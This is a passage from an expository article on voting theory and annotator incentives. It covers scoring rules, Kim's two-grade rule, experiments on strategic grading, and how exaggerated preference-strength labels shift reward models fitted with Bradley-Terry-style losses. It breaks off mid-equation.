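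Negative voting removes these equilibria. If voters ignored Z and voted only against X or Y, Z would win with no votes against it. The same logic can keep a terrible answer in contention. Myerson showed in his 1998 working paper of the same title that a candidate whom everyone dislikes may still have a chance under this kind of rule, since voters who use their votes against each other's favourites may not vote against it.

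The working paper also covers elections in which two of the three candidates take the same position. This can happen on an annotation panel if a language model produces two nearly identical answers and one different answer. Suppose a share $r$ of the panel prefers the twins. Each of these annotators gives 1 point to one twin, $B$ to the other and nothing to the third answer. The others give 1 point to the third answer, $A$ to one twin and nothing to the other. If both groups treat the twins evenly, each twin averages $r(1+B)/2 + (1-r)A/2$ points and the third answer averages $1-r$, so a twin wins when

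$$r > \frac{2-A}{3-A+B}.$$

Under plurality, the twins split their supporters' votes and need support from two thirds of the panel. Under negative voting they need only one third, because their opponents can't vote against both. The threshold is one half exactly when $A + B = 1$, as in the Borda count and approval voting. This agrees with Myerson's finding that such equilibria follow majority rule only if the scoring rule balances rewarding the best against punishing the worst.

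Basteck, in *Scoring Rules and Implementation in Iteratively Undominated Strategies*, reached a similar result without assuming an equilibrium. His voters only discard ballots they can never have a reason to cast, and then reason that others will do the same. He required that a unanimously preferred candidate always win and that, if everyone dislikes one candidate, the majority's choice between the other two win. Among three-candidate rules that fix the points for each rank, only the Borda count meets both requirements.

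### Private utilities and sincere ballots

Giles and Postl (2014), in *Equilibrium and effectiveness of two-parameter scoring rules*, studied how well these rules represent voters whose intensities differ and whose utilities are private. They proved that all symmetric equilibria, in which everyone follows the same strategy, are sincere and have a specific form. Under a wide range of assumptions there is only one such equilibrium, which let them compare the rules' performance under strategic voting.

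In voting theory, a ballot is sincere if it never gives an option more points than another option that the voter prefers. Both $(1, A, 0)$ and $(1, B, 0)$ are sincere for an annotator who ranks the answers X, Y, Z, however much she likes Y. A sincere annotator therefore ranks the answers honestly but may still misreport how much she likes Y.

The choice between $A$ and $B$ then depends on whether $u$, her utility for Y, is above a cut-off. If the higher score raises Y's chance of winning by $q$ and lowers X's by $p$, she should give it when $u$ is above $p/q$.

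Giles and Postl rated voting rules using a modified version of an effectiveness measure that Robert Weber proposed in 1978. In their computations, the most effective rules let voters express the intensity of their preferences, which plurality and the Borda count don't. Approval voting also does, but it is less effective than the best rules because it doesn't convey rankings unambiguously. In their working paper, *Equilibrium and Welfare of Two-Parameter Scoring Rules* (2012), they found that the best rule in the family loses significantly less welfare than plurality or approval voting.

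### Kim's theorem

Giles and Postl relied on numerical comparisons, but Kim (2013) proved in *Ordinal versus Cardinal Voting Rules* that some incentive compatible rule, which gives annotators no reason to lie, can use intensity to produce a higher expected total utility than any rule that uses only rankings. The theorem requires at least five annotators whose utilities are drawn independently from the same distribution. The options must also be symmetric beforehand, so that every ranking is equally likely and intensities follow the same pattern whatever the ranking. Because the annotators are alike beforehand, each can expect to benefit from using intensity.

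The best ranking-only rule gives the middle option a score equal to its average utility. If that utility, $u$, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the score is 1/2 and the rule is the Borda count. Honest ranking is then a best reply to honest colleagues. Each option is equally likely to be leading before an annotator adds her points, so she does best to give the most points to her favourite and the fewest to her least favourite. The difficulty is to let annotators report intensity while keeping honesty a best reply.

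Panels of two or four also qualify if the middle option is worth, on average, no more than the midpoint between the best and the worst. Kim does not cover panels of three, which limits its use for annotation because some datasets, such as the Nvidia dataset, have panels of that size.

The theorem extends to more than three options, but Kim's construction then uses intensity only when everyone has the same top three, and otherwise uses rankings alone. With four answers and five annotators, everyone shares a top three in only one panel out of 256, so the practical benefit is mostly limited to choices among three answers.

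The theorem doesn't help with pairs of answers either, although these are the most common format in preference data. Someone who prefers X to Y slightly and someone who prefers X strongly would make the same choices between lotteries over the two. *The Winner-Take-All Dilemma* (2022) explains that an incentive compatible rule can't give two such people different chances of getting X, because one of them would gain by copying the other's report. Kim cites earlier work showing that with two options no incentive compatible rule beats the best weighted majority vote.

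An exception can arise when annotators differ in predictable ways and the rule must ignore who cast each vote. Azrieli, Jain and Kim (2025), in *Anonymous voting in a heterogeneous society*, showed that majority rule is still best for two voters, but that with three or more, a rule that uses intensities sometimes does better. This is probably because the organiser can no longer give extra weight to the votes of people who tend to care more, and reported intensity partly makes up for this.

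### An example with two annotators

Kim's example has two annotators and three answers. All six rankings are equally likely, and an annotator's utility for the middle answer, $u$, is uniform between 0 and 1. An annotator reports "high" if $u$ is at least $1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.707, and "low" otherwise. The rule scores the middle answer at the average utility in the range for that report, which is about 0.854 for "high" and 0.354 for "low". A lottery settles ties.

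The table shows which answer wins when one annotator ranks X, Y, Z. "X or Y" means that each wins half the time.

| Colleague's ranking and report | Borda | She reports high | She reports low |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, Y, Z (either report) | X | X | X |
| X, Z, Y (either report) | X | X | X |
| Y, X, Z (high) | X or Y | X or Y | X |
| Y, X, Z (low) | X or Y | Y | X or Y |
| Y, Z, X (either report) | Y | Y | Y |
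| Z, X, Y (either report) | X | X | X |
| Z, Y, X (high) | X, Y or Z | Y | Y |
| Z, Y, X (low) | X, Y or Z | Y | X or Z |

Kim's rule improves on Borda in two situations. Suppose one annotator ranks the answers X, Y, Z. If the colleague ranks them Y, X, Z, they disagree only about whether X or Y is best, and Borda picks between those two at random. Under Kim's rule, if one annotator grades their middle answer high and the other grades theirs low, the rule picks the favorite of the one who graded low, who minds more about getting their second choice. If the colleague ranks the answers Z, Y, X, the two disagree completely, and Borda picks any of the three at random. Kim's rule picks Y, the middle answer for both, unless both grade it low.

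To see whether honesty pays, suppose the colleague is honest. He reports high with probability 0.293 and low with probability 0.707. After a high report from the first annotator, X wins against three of his six possible rankings, and also half the time when he ranks the answers Y, X, Z and reports high. X's chance is therefore $(3 + 0.293/2)/6$, or 0.524, and Y wins otherwise. The same method gives her chances after a low report:

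| Her report | X wins | Y wins | Z wins | Her expected utility if $u = 0.707$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.524 | 0.476 | 0 | 0.861 |
| Low | 0.667 | 0.274 | 0.059 | 0.861 |

A high report raises Y's chance by 0.201. Of this, 0.142 comes from X, her favourite, and 0.059 from Z. She gains if $0.201u > 0.142$, or $u$ is above 0.707. Someone exactly at the cut-off is indifferent, and everyone else strictly prefers the honest report.

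Under Kim's rule, the annotators' expected utilities add up to 117/72 (1.625), compared with 114/72 (about 1.583) under the Borda count. If the developer knew everyone's utilities and always chose the answer with the highest total, the sum would be 118/72. Kim's rule therefore achieves three quarters of the possible improvement over Borda.

### Choosing the wrong cut-off

The cut-off has to be 0.707. Kim doesn't work through other values, but we can use his table of outcomes to see what would happen with one. Suppose the developer tells annotators to report high whenever $u$ is at least 0.6, and scores the middle answer at the corresponding averages, 0.8 and 0.3. The table stays the same, because a high and a low score still add up to more than 1, and two low scores to less than 1. But an honest colleague now reports high more often, with probability 0.4.

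Write $\beta$ for the cut-off that the colleague uses. For any $\beta$ between 1/2 and 1, a high report costs an annotator $(1+\beta)/12$ of her favourite's chance and adds $(1+2\beta)/12$ to the chance of the middle answer. She should therefore report high only if

$$u \ge \frac{1+\beta}{1+2\beta}.$$

With $\beta = 0.6$, the right-hand side is about 0.727. An annotator whose utility for the middle answer is between 0.6 and 0.727 should report high according to her instructions, but she does better by reporting low, which understates her opinion of that answer. At $u = 0.65$, for example, a low report gives her an expected utility of 0.851 and a high report gives her 0.837.

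If her colleague reasons the same way and moves his cut-off to 0.727, her best cut-off becomes 0.704. His best reply to that is 0.708, and both cut-offs soon settle at 0.707, the only value that the formula maps to itself. The outcomes are then the same as under Kim's rule, as is the total utility of 117/72.

The developer's mistake therefore does no lasting harm to the choice of answer, but it distorts the data. He reads a low report as an average utility of 0.3 and a high one as 0.8, when the true averages are 0.354 and 0.854. If he trains a reward model on his estimates, it will underrate middle answers by about 0.05. The error would be harder to spot than the extreme grades on a free scale, because every annotator ranks the answers honestly and uses both grades.

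In the general proof, Kim looks for a self-reproducing cut-off in the same way. If the cut-off is close to 0, someone at the cut-off prefers a low report, because she has almost nothing to gain from the middle option. If it is close to 1, she prefers a high report, so her preference has to switch somewhere in between. If it switches abruptly, with no point of indifference, Kim creates one by changing how the rule breaks some ties.

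### How much the second grade is worth

In the same uniform model, two annotators get a total utility of 72/72 if the answer is chosen at random and 118/72 if it is chosen with perfect knowledge of their utilities. The table shows how much of this gap each rule closes when annotators vote strategically, for two annotators and for a very large panel. Kim gives the two-annotator totals for Borda and for his own rule, and the other figures come from applying the same assumptions.

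| Rule | Total utility of two annotators | Share of possible gain, two annotators | Share of possible gain, very large panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality or negative voting | 108/72 | 78% | 82% |
| Approval voting | 111.8/72 | 87% | 96% |
| Borda count | 114/72 | 91% | 95% |
| Two-grade rule | 117/72 | 98% | 99% |

These figures fit Giles and Postl's conclusion about approval voting. With two annotators, approval voting does worse than Borda because the ranking information it loses matters more than the intensity information it adds. On a very large panel, it does slightly better than Borda but still worse than a rule that records both ranking and intensity.

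The right scores depend on the size of the panel. On a very large panel where every close race is equally likely, the cut-off falls to 1/2, so the scores become 1/4 and 3/4. These add up to 1, as Myerson's condition for treating twin answers by majority rule requires. The scores for two annotators add up to about 1.2, so a developer who used them on a large panel would let twin answers win with 47% support.

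A developer who already uses rankings gains little from the second grade. With two annotators, it raises total utility by about 2.6%. A developer who asks each annotator only for her favourite would get most of the available improvement by asking for a full ranking.

### When some answers are known to be popular

Kim's theorem requires that no option have an advantage beforehand. In his example of what goes wrong without this condition, nearly everyone ranks X last, and those who do are split evenly over whether Y or Z is best.

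An annotator with the rare ranking X, Y, Z can gain by lying on a panel of two that uses the Borda count. If she is honest, Y wins when her colleague prefers Y. When he prefers Z, all three answers tie and Z has a one-in-three chance of winning. If she puts Y first instead, Y wins in both cases. As the other rankings become very rare, she gains from this lie whenever her $u$ is above 1/2.

An ordinary annotator has an even stronger reason to lie. Suppose she ranks the answers Y, Z, X and her colleague ranks them Z, Y, X. If both report honestly, Y and Z tie. But Y wins outright if she swaps Z and X on her ballot. She takes no risk as long as her colleague is honest, because he gives X nothing. If he also lies and ranks Y last, each answer gets 1 point, and X wins a third of the time although both annotators think it is the worst.

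The two-grade scores make this temptation less dangerous but don't remove it. An annotator can bury Z by giving X the low score. If both annotators bury each other's favourite this way, X gets 0.707 points while Y and Z get 1 each, so X can't win.

Better scores won't solve the problem in general. Kim cites a result by Dipjyoti Majumdar and Arunava Sen about rules that choose a winner from rankings without a lottery and always pick an option that everyone ranks first. For almost every uneven distribution of independent rankings, the only such rule that makes honesty a best reply is dictatorship, in which one person's favourite always wins. Kim shows that the result fails if the answers have a common order, such as from shortest to longest, and each person likes answers less the further they are from her ideal.

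Uneven expectations are probably normal in annotation. A developer can shuffle the answers and hide which model wrote them, but an annotator still reads the answers before she forms expectations about how her colleagues will rank them. If one answer contains an obvious factual error, she can guess that nearly everyone will rank it last. Symmetric expectations are more plausible for three competent poems than for three answers to a medical question.

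Annotators read the same material, which also undermines the assumption that their utilities are independent. An annotator who finds the middle answer nearly as good as the best may reasonably infer that her colleagues like it too. She would then expect different reports from them than an annotator who finds it nearly worthless, so a single table of probabilities for colleagues' reports no longer applies to both.

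### Why full use of intensity is out of reach

Two grades leave out much of what an annotator knows about her own preferences. Börgers and Postl (2009) proved in *Efficient Compromising* that, even in a very simple case, no rule can record $u$ exactly, keep everyone honest, and always choose the answer with the highest total utility.

In the model, one person ranks the options X, Y, Z and the other ranks them Z, Y, X, and both know this. Only their utilities $u_1$ and $u_2$ for the compromise Y are private. X and Z each give a total utility of 1, so the best rule picks Y whenever $u_1 + u_2$ is more than 1.

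If someone could raise Y's chance of winning without giving anything up, she would always overstate her liking for it. No money changes hands, so Börgers and Postl have her accept a lower chance that her favourite wins. The reduction has to be large enough to deter people who care little about Y, but small enough that people who care a lot will accept it.

One scheme chooses Y if the reported utilities add up to more than 1. Otherwise, it gives each person her favourite with a probability of 1 minus the other person's reported utility. The first person then faces a choice between Y, worth $u_1$ to her, and a lottery worth $1-u_2$. She prefers Y exactly when $u_1 + u_2$ is more than 1, so she has no reason to lie.

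The probabilities this scheme requires can add up to more than 1. If the utilities are 0.3 and 0.4, X must win with probability 0.6 and Z with probability 0.7. Börgers and Postl prove that any fully efficient and incentive compatible rule would need the same average probabilities. Those averages always add up to more than 1, and with uniformly distributed utilities they add up to 7/6.

The conflict is more severe if the developer gives one person's utility more weight than the other's. A fully efficient rule then never chooses the favourite of the person with less weight, so she has no chance of her favourite to give up in exchange for a better chance of the middle option. *A General Impossibility Theorem on Pareto Efficiency and Bayesian Incentive Compatibility* (2023) presents a broader version of the conflict and traces it to the incentive to exaggerate in voting rules that add up scores.

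Börgers and Postl also calculated how close an incentive compatible rule can get to full efficiency. They divided each person's possible utilities into 80 equally spaced levels and found the best rule by computer. With uniformly distributed utilities and equal weights, the rule loses only about 0.015% of the total utility that full efficiency would give. It nearly always picks the compromise when a fully informed developer would, except when one of the two people values it at less than about 0.08. They repeated the calculation for 100 different distributions of utility, and the loss was always below 0.025%.

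Two grades do noticeably worse in this setting. Suppose each person reports high or low. Y wins if at least one person reports high, and a coin toss picks X or Z if both report low. The cut-off is 1/2, and with uniform utilities the rule loses about 3.6% of total utility.

The two-grade rule has the advantage of being easy to explain. The computed rule needs a separate set of probabilities for each of 6,400 pairs of reports, and Börgers and Postl found no pattern in how it divides the remaining chances between X and Z. With the computed rule, an annotator would have to take on trust that honesty was in her interest, and the developer would have to know the distribution of utilities and be willing to choose some answers by lottery.

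## How people grade when exaggeration could pay

In theory, people on a large panel who grade only to influence the result should give almost only the highest and lowest grades, and adding levels to the scale should make no difference to them. Most French voters who tried graded ballots in 2017 did not grade this way. Exaggeration was much more common in a laboratory experiment that paid people according to the result and let them learn from repeated rounds.

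### Graded ballots at a French election

*Some regrettable grading scale effects under different versions of evaluative voting* (Baujard, Igersheim and Lebon, 2020) reports an experiment run during the first round of the 2017 French presidential election. The researchers invited people at four polling stations to vote again under experimental rules. More than half agreed, 661 in Hérouville-Saint-Clair in Normandy and 1,016 in Strasbourg. Each participant filled in an approval ballot for the eleven candidates and also graded them on a numerical scale that the researchers picked at random. In Hérouville the scale ran from 0 to 3 or from 0 to 5, and a blank counted as 0.

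| Hérouville ballots | Scale 0 to 3 | Scale 0 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Only top and bottom grades | 11.7% | 4.5% |
| Only top and bottom grades for the five major candidates | 18% | 8.7% |
| Top grade given to at least one candidate | 83.5% | 65.0% |

The second row is the fairer test of strategy because a grade for a candidate with no chance of winning has no effect, so even a strategic voter has no reason to misreport it.

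Voters were randomly assigned a scale, so both groups should contain about the same share of strategic voters, who should use the end grades on either scale. Honest voters are less likely to choose an end grade on the longer scale, because each level covers a narrower range of opinion, and this would explain the drop between the two columns. Most of the 18% were probably honest voters with strong views, and the share who followed the theory in full was probably below 9%.

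Voters used the middle of the scale more often for some candidates than for others. About 42% of the grades for Emmanuel Macron, a centrist, fell between the ends of the shorter scale, and about 59% did on the longer one. For Marine Le Pen, on the far right, the figures were about 12% and 13%. These percentages combine the researchers' figures for people who approved and did not approve of each candidate.

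Voters who never gave the top grade gave up some of their influence. Someone whose grades run from 0 to 3 on a scale from 0 to 5 has three fifths of the possible effect on the gap between her favourite and least favourite candidates. Baujard and colleagues consider this unequal influence a drawback of long scales.

The length of the scale hardly affected the ranking. In Hérouville, the left-wing candidate Jean-Luc Mélenchon came first under approval voting and on both scales, and the order changed only near the bottom. The participants were well to the left of the country, so the researchers reweighted the ballots to match the official result. Macron then came first under all three rules, while François Fillon and Le Pen, fourth and fifth on the shorter scale, swapped places on the longer one.

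Negative numbers had a larger effect. In Strasbourg, some participants graded candidates from 0 to 2 and others from −1 to 1, with a blank counting as the lowest grade on both scales. Both scales have three levels, so a strategic voter should treat them alike. Yet all six minor candidates did significantly better on the negative scale, even after 1 was added to its grades to make the two comparable. Jacques Cheminade, whom few voters knew, scored 0.14 on the first scale and 0.37 on the second. Many voters who did not support a little-known candidate apparently disliked giving him a negative mark and chose 0 instead. The winner also changed, from Mélenchon on the first scale to Benoît Hamon on the second, although only about 250 voters used each scale and the two candidates were close.

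These ballots did not decide an election, so they are weak evidence of how people would grade if the result counted. Baujard and colleagues expect more strategic voting if a country adopted the method, because parties and the media would explain how to use it.

### When the experimenter assigns the preferences

Researchers can't tell whether a real voter's grade is exaggerated without knowing her true opinion. Laboratory experiments solve this problem by assigning participants preferences over the outcomes and paying them when they get an outcome they were assigned to prefer.

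In *Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems* (Puppe and Rollmann, 2021), 120 participants in groups of five divided 100 units of money among three public projects. Each participant was assigned an ideal division and earned more the closer the result came to it. Pay fell steeply with distance from the ideal, so a participant who would have earned €2.00 for an exact match got €1.05 if 2 units went to the wrong project.

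Half the groups used the average of the five proposals. A participant whose ideal was 70, 10 and 20 could then do best by proposing 100 for the first project and nothing for the others, much as an annotator who wants a final score of 8 reports a 10. When participants knew only their own ideals, the share of honest proposals fell from 21% in the first round to 2% in the fifth. Over the whole experiment, participants were honest 5.7% of the time when honesty was not the equilibrium strategy. About 36% of all proposals matched the equilibrium that the researchers thought easiest to find, and 49% matched it or came close. Participants played equilibrium strategies more often when they could see everyone's ideals.

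Participants were less successful when the best proposal was harder to work out. In one set of ideals, the equilibrium required two of the five participants to put all their money on a project other than their favourite. Only 11% of proposals in that set matched the equilibrium, although 28% were a best reply to the previous round. Many people seem to learn simply to push towards what they want, without working out the full equilibrium.

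The other groups used a version of the median, under which honesty was an equilibrium strategy for 18 of the 20 assigned roles. Only 19% of their proposals were honest, compared with 6% under averaging. Most false proposals under the median didn't hurt the person making them, because one vote often couldn't change the result. Some participants wrote that they had misreported to irritate the others. A false report by itself is therefore poor evidence of strategy, much weaker than the growing number of proposals at the extremes that the theory predicts.

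*Strategy versus sincerity in mean voting* (Marchese and Montefiori, 2011) reports an earlier experiment on a simpler problem, in which the average vote set the quantity of a single public good. The result fell between what honest voting and fully strategic voting would have produced.

### Burying a rival or backing the likely winner

People were more cautious when exaggeration could backfire. In *(When and how) do voters try to manipulate?* (Kube and Puppe, 2008), groups of three voted on four options using the Borda count, in which each voter gives the options 4, 3, 2 and 1 points. One voter in each group knew the others' preferences. She earned 14 tokens if A won, 9 for B, 3 for C and nothing for D, with each token worth €0.30. The table shows three of her possible ballots and the resulting totals if the other two vote honestly.

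| Her points for A, B, C, D | Totals for A, B, C, D | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 3, 2, 1 (honest) | 9, 10, 8, 3 | B |
| 4, 1, 2, 3 (buries B) | 9, 8, 8, 5 | A |
| 3, 4, 2, 1 (backs B) | 8, 11, 8, 3 | B |

Burying B gains her 5 tokens, but A then wins by one point. If the colleague who prefers A to C swaps those two options, C wins and she gets 3 tokens instead of 9.

In two versions of the experiment, only 11% and 17% of informed voters cast a ballot that would have made A win if their colleagues voted honestly. In both versions, 47% put B first instead. When informed voters could also see their colleagues' actual votes, casting a false ballot was no longer risky, and about half of those who could gain from doing so did.

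Kube and Puppe interpret the votes for B as satisficing, or settling for a result that is good enough. But a voter who feared a close race between B and C might also back B to maximise her expected pay, just as a strategic annotator gives her second choice full marks if she mainly wants to stop her last choice. On either interpretation, these voters overstated their support for a compromise. A developer who looked only for annotators exaggerating the gap between their favourite and the other answers would miss this kind of misreporting.

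A later control experiment, in which participants knew nothing about one another, helps to separate strategic misreporting from noise. In the role that had been informed in the earlier experiment, 81% of people now voted honestly, compared with 31% when informed. The information therefore caused most of the informed voters' misreporting. But 19% of people in that role misreported without it, as did 27% in the other two roles. Some of them may have misreported because they had made the effort to come to the laboratory and wanted something to do.

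In *Preference Intensity in Positional Voting*, Mata-Pérez, Laruelle and colleagues (2014) varied both the points for a voter's second choice and what she earned if it won. People misreported less when either was higher, as the theory predicts.

### A vote with real preferences

Assigning preferences to participants lets experimenters measure shading, but it may also make participants less reluctant to shade, because exaggerating a number they were given doesn't misrepresent their own opinions.

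Puppe and Rollmann (2022), in *Participation in Voting over Budget Allocations*, had people vote on their own preferences. They invited 510 students, in groups of 17, to divide €100 per group between a campus bicycle workshop and a campus garden. Half the groups used the average of the votes and half used the median. The researchers expected the votes to be more spread out under averaging, where exaggeration pays, but found no significant difference. They concluded that strategic voting was much less common than laboratory results suggest.

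The students who voted under averaging had some influence, since each moved the result by €4.48 on average. But they voted only once and couldn't learn from earlier results. They also earned nothing from the outcome, and may not have cared much whether the workshop got €50 or €60.

### Users who train a recommender

Recommendation algorithms give people a more personal reason to think about how their feedback will be used. For *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) built a music player, recruited 750 people to use it and analysed data from 657 of them. The player chose songs at random, regardless of what people clicked, so differences in behaviour couldn't come from differences in the music.

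Half the participants expected personal recommendations at the end. The others believed the study was about the general public's tastes. After a warm-up session, some participants read that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, and others read that it would give more weight to listening time. The rest received no such information.

Participants in the likes group liked or disliked 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 in the listening-time group. The instructions about listening time didn't mention likes, so participants in that group seem to have concluded on their own that likes no longer mattered much. People who expected recommendations also gave 3.6 more likes and dislikes than those who didn't. The difference was 4.7 among frequent users of music services and 1.5 among the rest, which makes sense if people who care more about recommendations put more effort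 into shaping them.

Cen and colleagues found no clear sign that information about the algorithm affected people who expected recommendations more than those who didn't. This result fits less well with strategic behavior, which should have produced such a difference. The researchers suggest that participants already believed, from experience with other services, that likes were the best way to steer an algorithm. Some may also have followed habits from those services even when they had nothing to gain.

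The experiment mainly measured how much feedback people gave, and more feedback isn't necessarily less honest. Someone who presses "like" on every song she likes gives the algorithm better information than someone who rarely presses anything. The evidence of misreporting comes from a survey at the end, in which nearly half the participants said they acted strategically on real platforms. Some ignored content they liked because they didn't want to see too much of it. But the survey question gave examples of such behaviour, which may have encouraged people to say yes.

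### What would count as evidence from annotators

None of these experiments involved paid annotators grading AI outputs. Such annotators usually have less to gain from exaggerating than a music listener training an algorithm for herself, and less chance to learn how. The participants who learned to exaggerate in the laboratory saw the result after every round, but an annotator may never find out what effect her grades had.

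A developer who finds many extreme grades in her data should therefore consider other explanations first:

- **Scale habits.** Some people use the ends of a scale freely and others avoid them. Baujard and colleagues also point out that there is more than one honest way to grade. A voter can give her favourite the top grade even if she thinks little of all the candidates, or she can keep that grade for someone who deserves it. The first voter may look as if she is exaggerating when she is only using the scale differently.
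- **Strong feelings.** Among the Hérouville voters who did not approve of Le Pen, 93% gave her a 0 on either scale. About 40% of those who did not approve of Macron gave him a middle grade on the shorter scale. Voters who pushed every rejected candidate to the bottom would not have treated the two so differently.
- **Inattention.** A careless annotator may click the same end of the scale every time. The form can also turn missing answers into extreme ones, as it would have done in France if a voter had skipped a candidate without realising that a blank counted as the lowest grade.

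An experiment could separate these causes by changing one thing at a time while annotators grade the same answers on a scale from 0 to 10. The table assumes that an annotator wants the panel's score to be close to her own opinion and understands how the developer calculates that score.

| Cause of extreme grades | Use the median instead of the average | Tell her that colleagues grade higher | Relabel the levels | Repeat the task with the answers in a different order |
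|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy | Less extreme | Her grade falls | No change | No change |
| Scale habits | No change | No change | Grades may shift | No change |
| Strong feelings | No change | No change | Little change | No change |
| Inattention | No change | No change | Little change | Grades don't follow the answers |

Telling annotators about their colleagues' grades is the most revealing of these tests, because strategy and conformity have opposite effects. Suppose an annotator on a panel of five thinks an answer deserves a 6.5 and wants the panel's average to match. She needs to report 8.5 if she expects her colleagues to average 6, but only 4.5 if she expects them to average 7. Someone who wanted to fit in would instead raise her grade when she expected a higher average. Researchers could vary this information without deceiving anyone by showing each annotator the real average of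 a different random subset of her colleagues.

An experiment that compares the average with the median is safer than one that compares using the strengths of annotators' preferences with ignoring them. Annotators who know the developer will ignore the strengths may stop thinking about them, and their grades would then differ for reasons unrelated to strategy. But annotators would need practice with both rules, since the Karlsruhe participants often misreported under the median when they had nothing to gain.

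Researchers should also vary the annotators' stake in the result, for example by having only some of them use the finished model. If extreme grades are strategic, switching from the average grade to the median should reduce them more among annotators who will use the model than among those who won't. If the switch has the same effect in both groups, the cause is more likely to be the instructions or how people understood the scale.

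## How misreported labels change a reward model

When a panel votes on a few answers, the developer can read the score or the winner directly from the ballots. To train a reward model, he instead fits the scores of many answers at once to thousands of comparisons, and the effect of an exaggerated grade depends on the formula he uses. The standard formula ignores how strongly annotators say they prefer an answer, but they still have a way to exaggerate.

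### Gaps come from disagreement

With $r$ for an answer's reward, the Bradley-Terry formula is:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

Two answers with equal rewards are equally likely to be chosen, and a reward gap of 2.2 gives the higher-reward answer a 90% chance. Lambert explains that developers fit the rewards by maximum likelihood, meaning they choose the rewards that make the annotators' actual choices most probable.

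If several people compare a single pair, A and B, the fitted reward gap is the logarithm of the ratio of A's votes to B's. With three votes out of five for A, the gap is $\ln(3/2)$, or 0.41, and with four it is 1.39. If all five prefer A, the best-fitting gap is infinite, and the trained model's gap stays finite only if training penalizes large rewards or stops early.

The gap therefore measures how many people agree, which can be a poor guide to importance. Whitfill and Slocum note that nearly everyone would choose the better answer whether it corrected an obvious spelling mistake or dangerous medical advice, so the formula treats the two improvements as equally large.

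An annotator who already prefers A can't widen this gap by calling A "much better", because the developer records only that A won. But a false label on one pair can shift the rewards of similar answers. Most datasets contain only one comparison of any given pair, as Whitfill and Slocum point out, so the reward model has to use similar pairs to estimate how often people would agree.

Whitfill and Slocum's alternative is to fit the gap by least squares to the amount annotators say they would pay for the better answer. As with averaging, annotators have an incentive to exaggerate, but here no top grade limits how far they can go. Whitfill and Slocum suggest dividing each annotator's amounts by their standard deviation, so an annotator who multiplies every amount by ten gains nothing. She can still gain by naming large sums for the improvements she cares about and small ones for the rest.

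### What one exaggerated grade does

Developers who want to use grades of strength usually modify the Bradley-Terry loss, the quantity that training minimises. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, describe three common modifications. For a label that prefers A, with $\Delta = r_A - r_B$, the losses are:

- **Margin:** $-\log\sigma(\Delta - m)$, where $m$ might be 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". A stronger grade demands a larger gap.
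- **Scaled:** $-m\log\sigma(\Delta)$, with the same values of $m$. A stronger grade counts for more.
- **Soft label:** $-p\log\sigma(\Delta) - (1-p)\log\sigma(-\Delta)$, where $p$ might be 0.75, 0.85 or 0.95. The developer treats the grade as the chance that A beats B.

Suppose three annotators think A is slightly better than B and two think B is slightly better than A. One of A's supporters reports "much better" instead. The table gives the fitted gap between A and B before and after this misreport, if no other data affect the two answers.

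| Loss | Gap with honest grades | Gap with one exaggerated grade |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Margin | 0.73 | 1.15 |
| Scaled, weights 1, 2, 3 | 0.41 | 0.92 |
| Scaled, weights 1, 3, 10 | 0.41 | 1.79 |
| Soft label | 0.20 | 0.36 |

The scaled loss in effect adds up points for each response, and the fitted odds are A's points divided by B's, so the exaggerated grade raises the odds from 3:2 to 5:2. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), which introduced this loss, compares it to sampling a pair more often when the preference is stronger. An annotator who reports "much better" in effect votes three times. She would vote ten times under the weights 1, 3 and 10, which *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) takes from an earlier reward model, INF-ORM. The language model GPT-4o judged the preference strengths for INF-ORM,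 so no annotator could exploit those weights there.

With soft labels, the fitted chance that A wins is the mean of the annotators' values of $p$. In the example, this mean rises from 0.55 to 0.59. If four annotators honestly report "much better" and a fifth honestly reports "slightly better", her grade lowers A's fitted chance from 0.95 to 0.91, although she prefers A too. She has the same reason to exaggerate as a grader on a panel that averages its members' grades.

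*Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (2024) defines such labels as any fixed set of numbers between 0 and 1, so they need not come from raters grading how strongly they prefer an answer. In *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024), a label can be the share of raters who chose an answer. One of five raters can still move that share by 20 percentage points by switching her choice, but she can't report a preference as stronger than it is.

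Developers accept the risk of exaggeration because preference strengths can improve a reward model. On RewardBench, a test of whether a reward model scores the better of two answers higher, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues got 91.5% with the plain loss, the same with margins, and 92.7% with the scaled loss. Nvidia used the scaled loss again for the larger follow-up dataset, HelpSteer3-Preference.

### Learned boundaries between grades

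Afsharrad and colleagues object that developers choose the margins and weights by hand. Their method divides the range of possible reward gaps into grades and learns the boundaries between grades together with the rewards. If every annotator exaggerates, the boundary for "much better" can move to a smaller gap and correct for much of the exaggeration, but because all annotators share the boundaries, they can't correct properly for exaggeration by only one faction. Even then, one label can never pull on the gap harder than an ordinary binary label can, whereas the scaled loss multiplies the pull by the weight.

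Afsharrad and colleagues also tested wrong labels by moving them one level up or down. Accuracy on RewardBench stayed between 80.8% and 84.6%, even when they altered every label, compared with 84.3% for clean data. Each label was equally likely to move up or down, so the errors mostly cancelled out, although the paper calls this "systematic shift noise" and presents it as a model of annotators who consistently misjudge the strength of a preference. A faction that always exaggerated in favour of the same kind of answer would push the rewards in one direction. RewardBench also checks only which answer scores higher, so it would miss many distortions in the size of the gap between scores.

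### Bradley-Terry as a Borda count

Discarding strengths doesn't remove the problem, even though a binary label can't be exaggerated. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) showed why in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They studied hidden context, their term for anything that affects annotators' choices but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity. They proved that when hidden context is present, Bradley-Terry fitting ranks answers by their Borda count, which here is the average chance that an answer beats another answer.

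The reason is visible in the fitting condition. Ignoring any penalty on large rewards, the best-fitting rewards satisfy, for every answer A,

$$\sum_{c \neq A} \sigma(r_A - r_c) = \sum_{c \neq A} p(A,c),$$

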